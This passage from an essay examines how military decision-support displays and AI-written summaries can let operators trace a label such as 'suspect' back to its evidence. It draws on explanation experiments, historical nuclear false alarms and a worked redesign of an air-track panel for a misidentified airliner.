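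Their trust in the agent also rose, but trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. In the follow-up experiment, the display of uncertainty that improved people's choices did not significantly raise their trust. In a different Army simulation, an agent suggested route changes for a convoy. Short explanations reduced people's reliance on its bad advice, but superfluous information made their performance worse.

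These results apply only partly to false labels, because people in the IMPACT trials received reports that the agent did not have and could judge its reasoning against them. Transparency about reasoning also differs from traceability to evidence. An agent can accurately explain how it got from a wrong IFF reply to the label "suspect".

More recent design guidance reflects this. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, drew 14 design rules from 120 articles. They argue that automation cannot reliably recognise when it has misinterpreted the world. For example, mud on a vehicle's sensors may make its software detect obstacles on an empty road. They therefore recommend that displays show the automation's interpretation beside other information about the world, and identify which data the automation has and which only people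 have. Twenty-one practitioners helped refine the rules by using them to evaluate designs. This tested whether designers can use the rules, but Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical testing.

### AI-written summaries with links

Maven already uses language models to summarise documents, and an obvious way to make the summaries traceable is to link each sentence to the passage behind it. A planner who reads that a building is a naval facility could click the link and find that the source is a database record from 2012. This would be a big improvement over the sentence alone, but only if the planner opens the link. If opening and reading each passage takes 18 seconds, checking a summary with twelve links takes more than three and a half minutes.

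A link also shows only where a sentence came from. The linked passage may not support the sentence, or it may be out of date. Omissions are harder to deal with, because a summary that leaves out an analyst's doubt contains no link to it. The software could reduce this problem by listing which collections it searched, which it could not reach, and which documents conflicted with the summary. For the school in Minab, a note that the analysts' comments were not connected might have been the most useful line on the page.

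The experiments on TADMUS and IMPACT used short, structured explanations, so they are weak evidence about fluent prose. A better test would give planners summaries in which some sentences link to passages that do not support them and others omit a contrary report, then count how many of each the planners find. I expect them to find more of the bad links than of the omissions.

### When the check shares the fault

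Tracing a symbol back to its evidence helps only if the fault lies between the evidence and the screen. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet early-warning satellite system caused a false alarm, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. An officer who checked the satellite data would have found the same false attack. Only a different kind of sensor, such as a ground radar, could have contradicted it. The American system used both infrared satellites and radar partly for this reason.

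Several displays can also share one source without anyone realising. On 3 June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon both received the false numbers through NORAD. Their numbers differed because the chip failed at random. If they had matched, the agreement between command posts might have looked like confirmation. Similarly, three allied ships passing on the same track can look like three independent sources. Provenance lets software trace each report back to its sensor and display "three reports, one radar", so operators can count origins instead of reports.

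More explanation is not always safer. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that dashboards that explain an AI's output add complexity, which can weaken human control. A crew may also put more trust in a label just because it comes with a source and a time, even if nobody opens the record.

### One air track, redesigned

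Suppose an airliner is climbing towards a warship at 380 knots. The software has labelled it "suspect" because a military IFF reply seemed to come from it. The aircraft is 38 nautical miles away, and the captain wants a decision before it reaches 20 miles, which gives the crew about 2 minutes and 50 seconds.

In the first 5 seconds, the operator sees the standard frame for a suspect aircraft, which flies half a mile in that time. Beside the frame, an arrow shows that the aircraft is climbing, a line of text reads "1 IFF reply, 50 s old", and a mark shows that two sources conflict. Without touching anything, the operator knows that the label depends on a single reply and that something is wrong with it.

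The operator clicks on the symbol, which selects this aircraft whatever its number, and a panel opens.

| Attribute | Value | Source | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 37 miles, bearing 025 | Own radar, unbroken track | 3 s |
| Altitude | 9,000 feet, climbing | Own radar | 3 s |
| Civil IFF | Nine replies, same range as the radar track | Own IFF | 5 s |
| Military IFF | One reply from 47 miles, when this track was at 43 | Own IFF | 55 s |
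| Identity | Suspect | Software rule, from the military reply | 55 s |
| Flight schedule | Not checked | None | None |
| Radio contact | Not tried | None | None |

By 30 seconds, the aircraft is 35 miles away, and the operator has read the panel and can explain the conflict. The military reply came from four miles behind the aircraft, so it probably belongs to something else. The operator also knows what nobody has checked yet.

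The crew has time for several tests in the next minute and a half. The operator interrogates the aircraft again with the range gate locked to it and gets only the civil reply. The operator then aims a second interrogation at 47 miles and gets the military code from the direction of the airport. To check that the equipment works, the operator interrogates a friendly helicopter and gets the right answer. Meanwhile, a colleague checks that another ship is not just repeating this ship's track, then asks what its own radar and IFF show. Someone else tries the radio and checks the flight schedule.

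At 120 seconds the aircraft is 25 miles away, and about 50 seconds remain. The only evidence for the label "suspect" no longer supports it. The aircraft may still be a fighter, because a fighter can also answer in the civil mode alone, but the captain can now decide based on what the crew knows. If the aircraft had been an F-14 using its military code, the reply would have come from the same range as the radar track, the conflict mark would not have appeared, and the second interrogation would have confirmed the label.

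The timetable depends on the target's speed. A missile at 1,500 knots covers 50 miles in 120 seconds, so the crew would have to act on what it could learn in the first 5 seconds and perhaps the next few. The tests are also less useful when an aircraft sends no reply. The panel would show that the IFF equipment had passed its test and received nothing, which could equally mean a failed transponder or an attacker.
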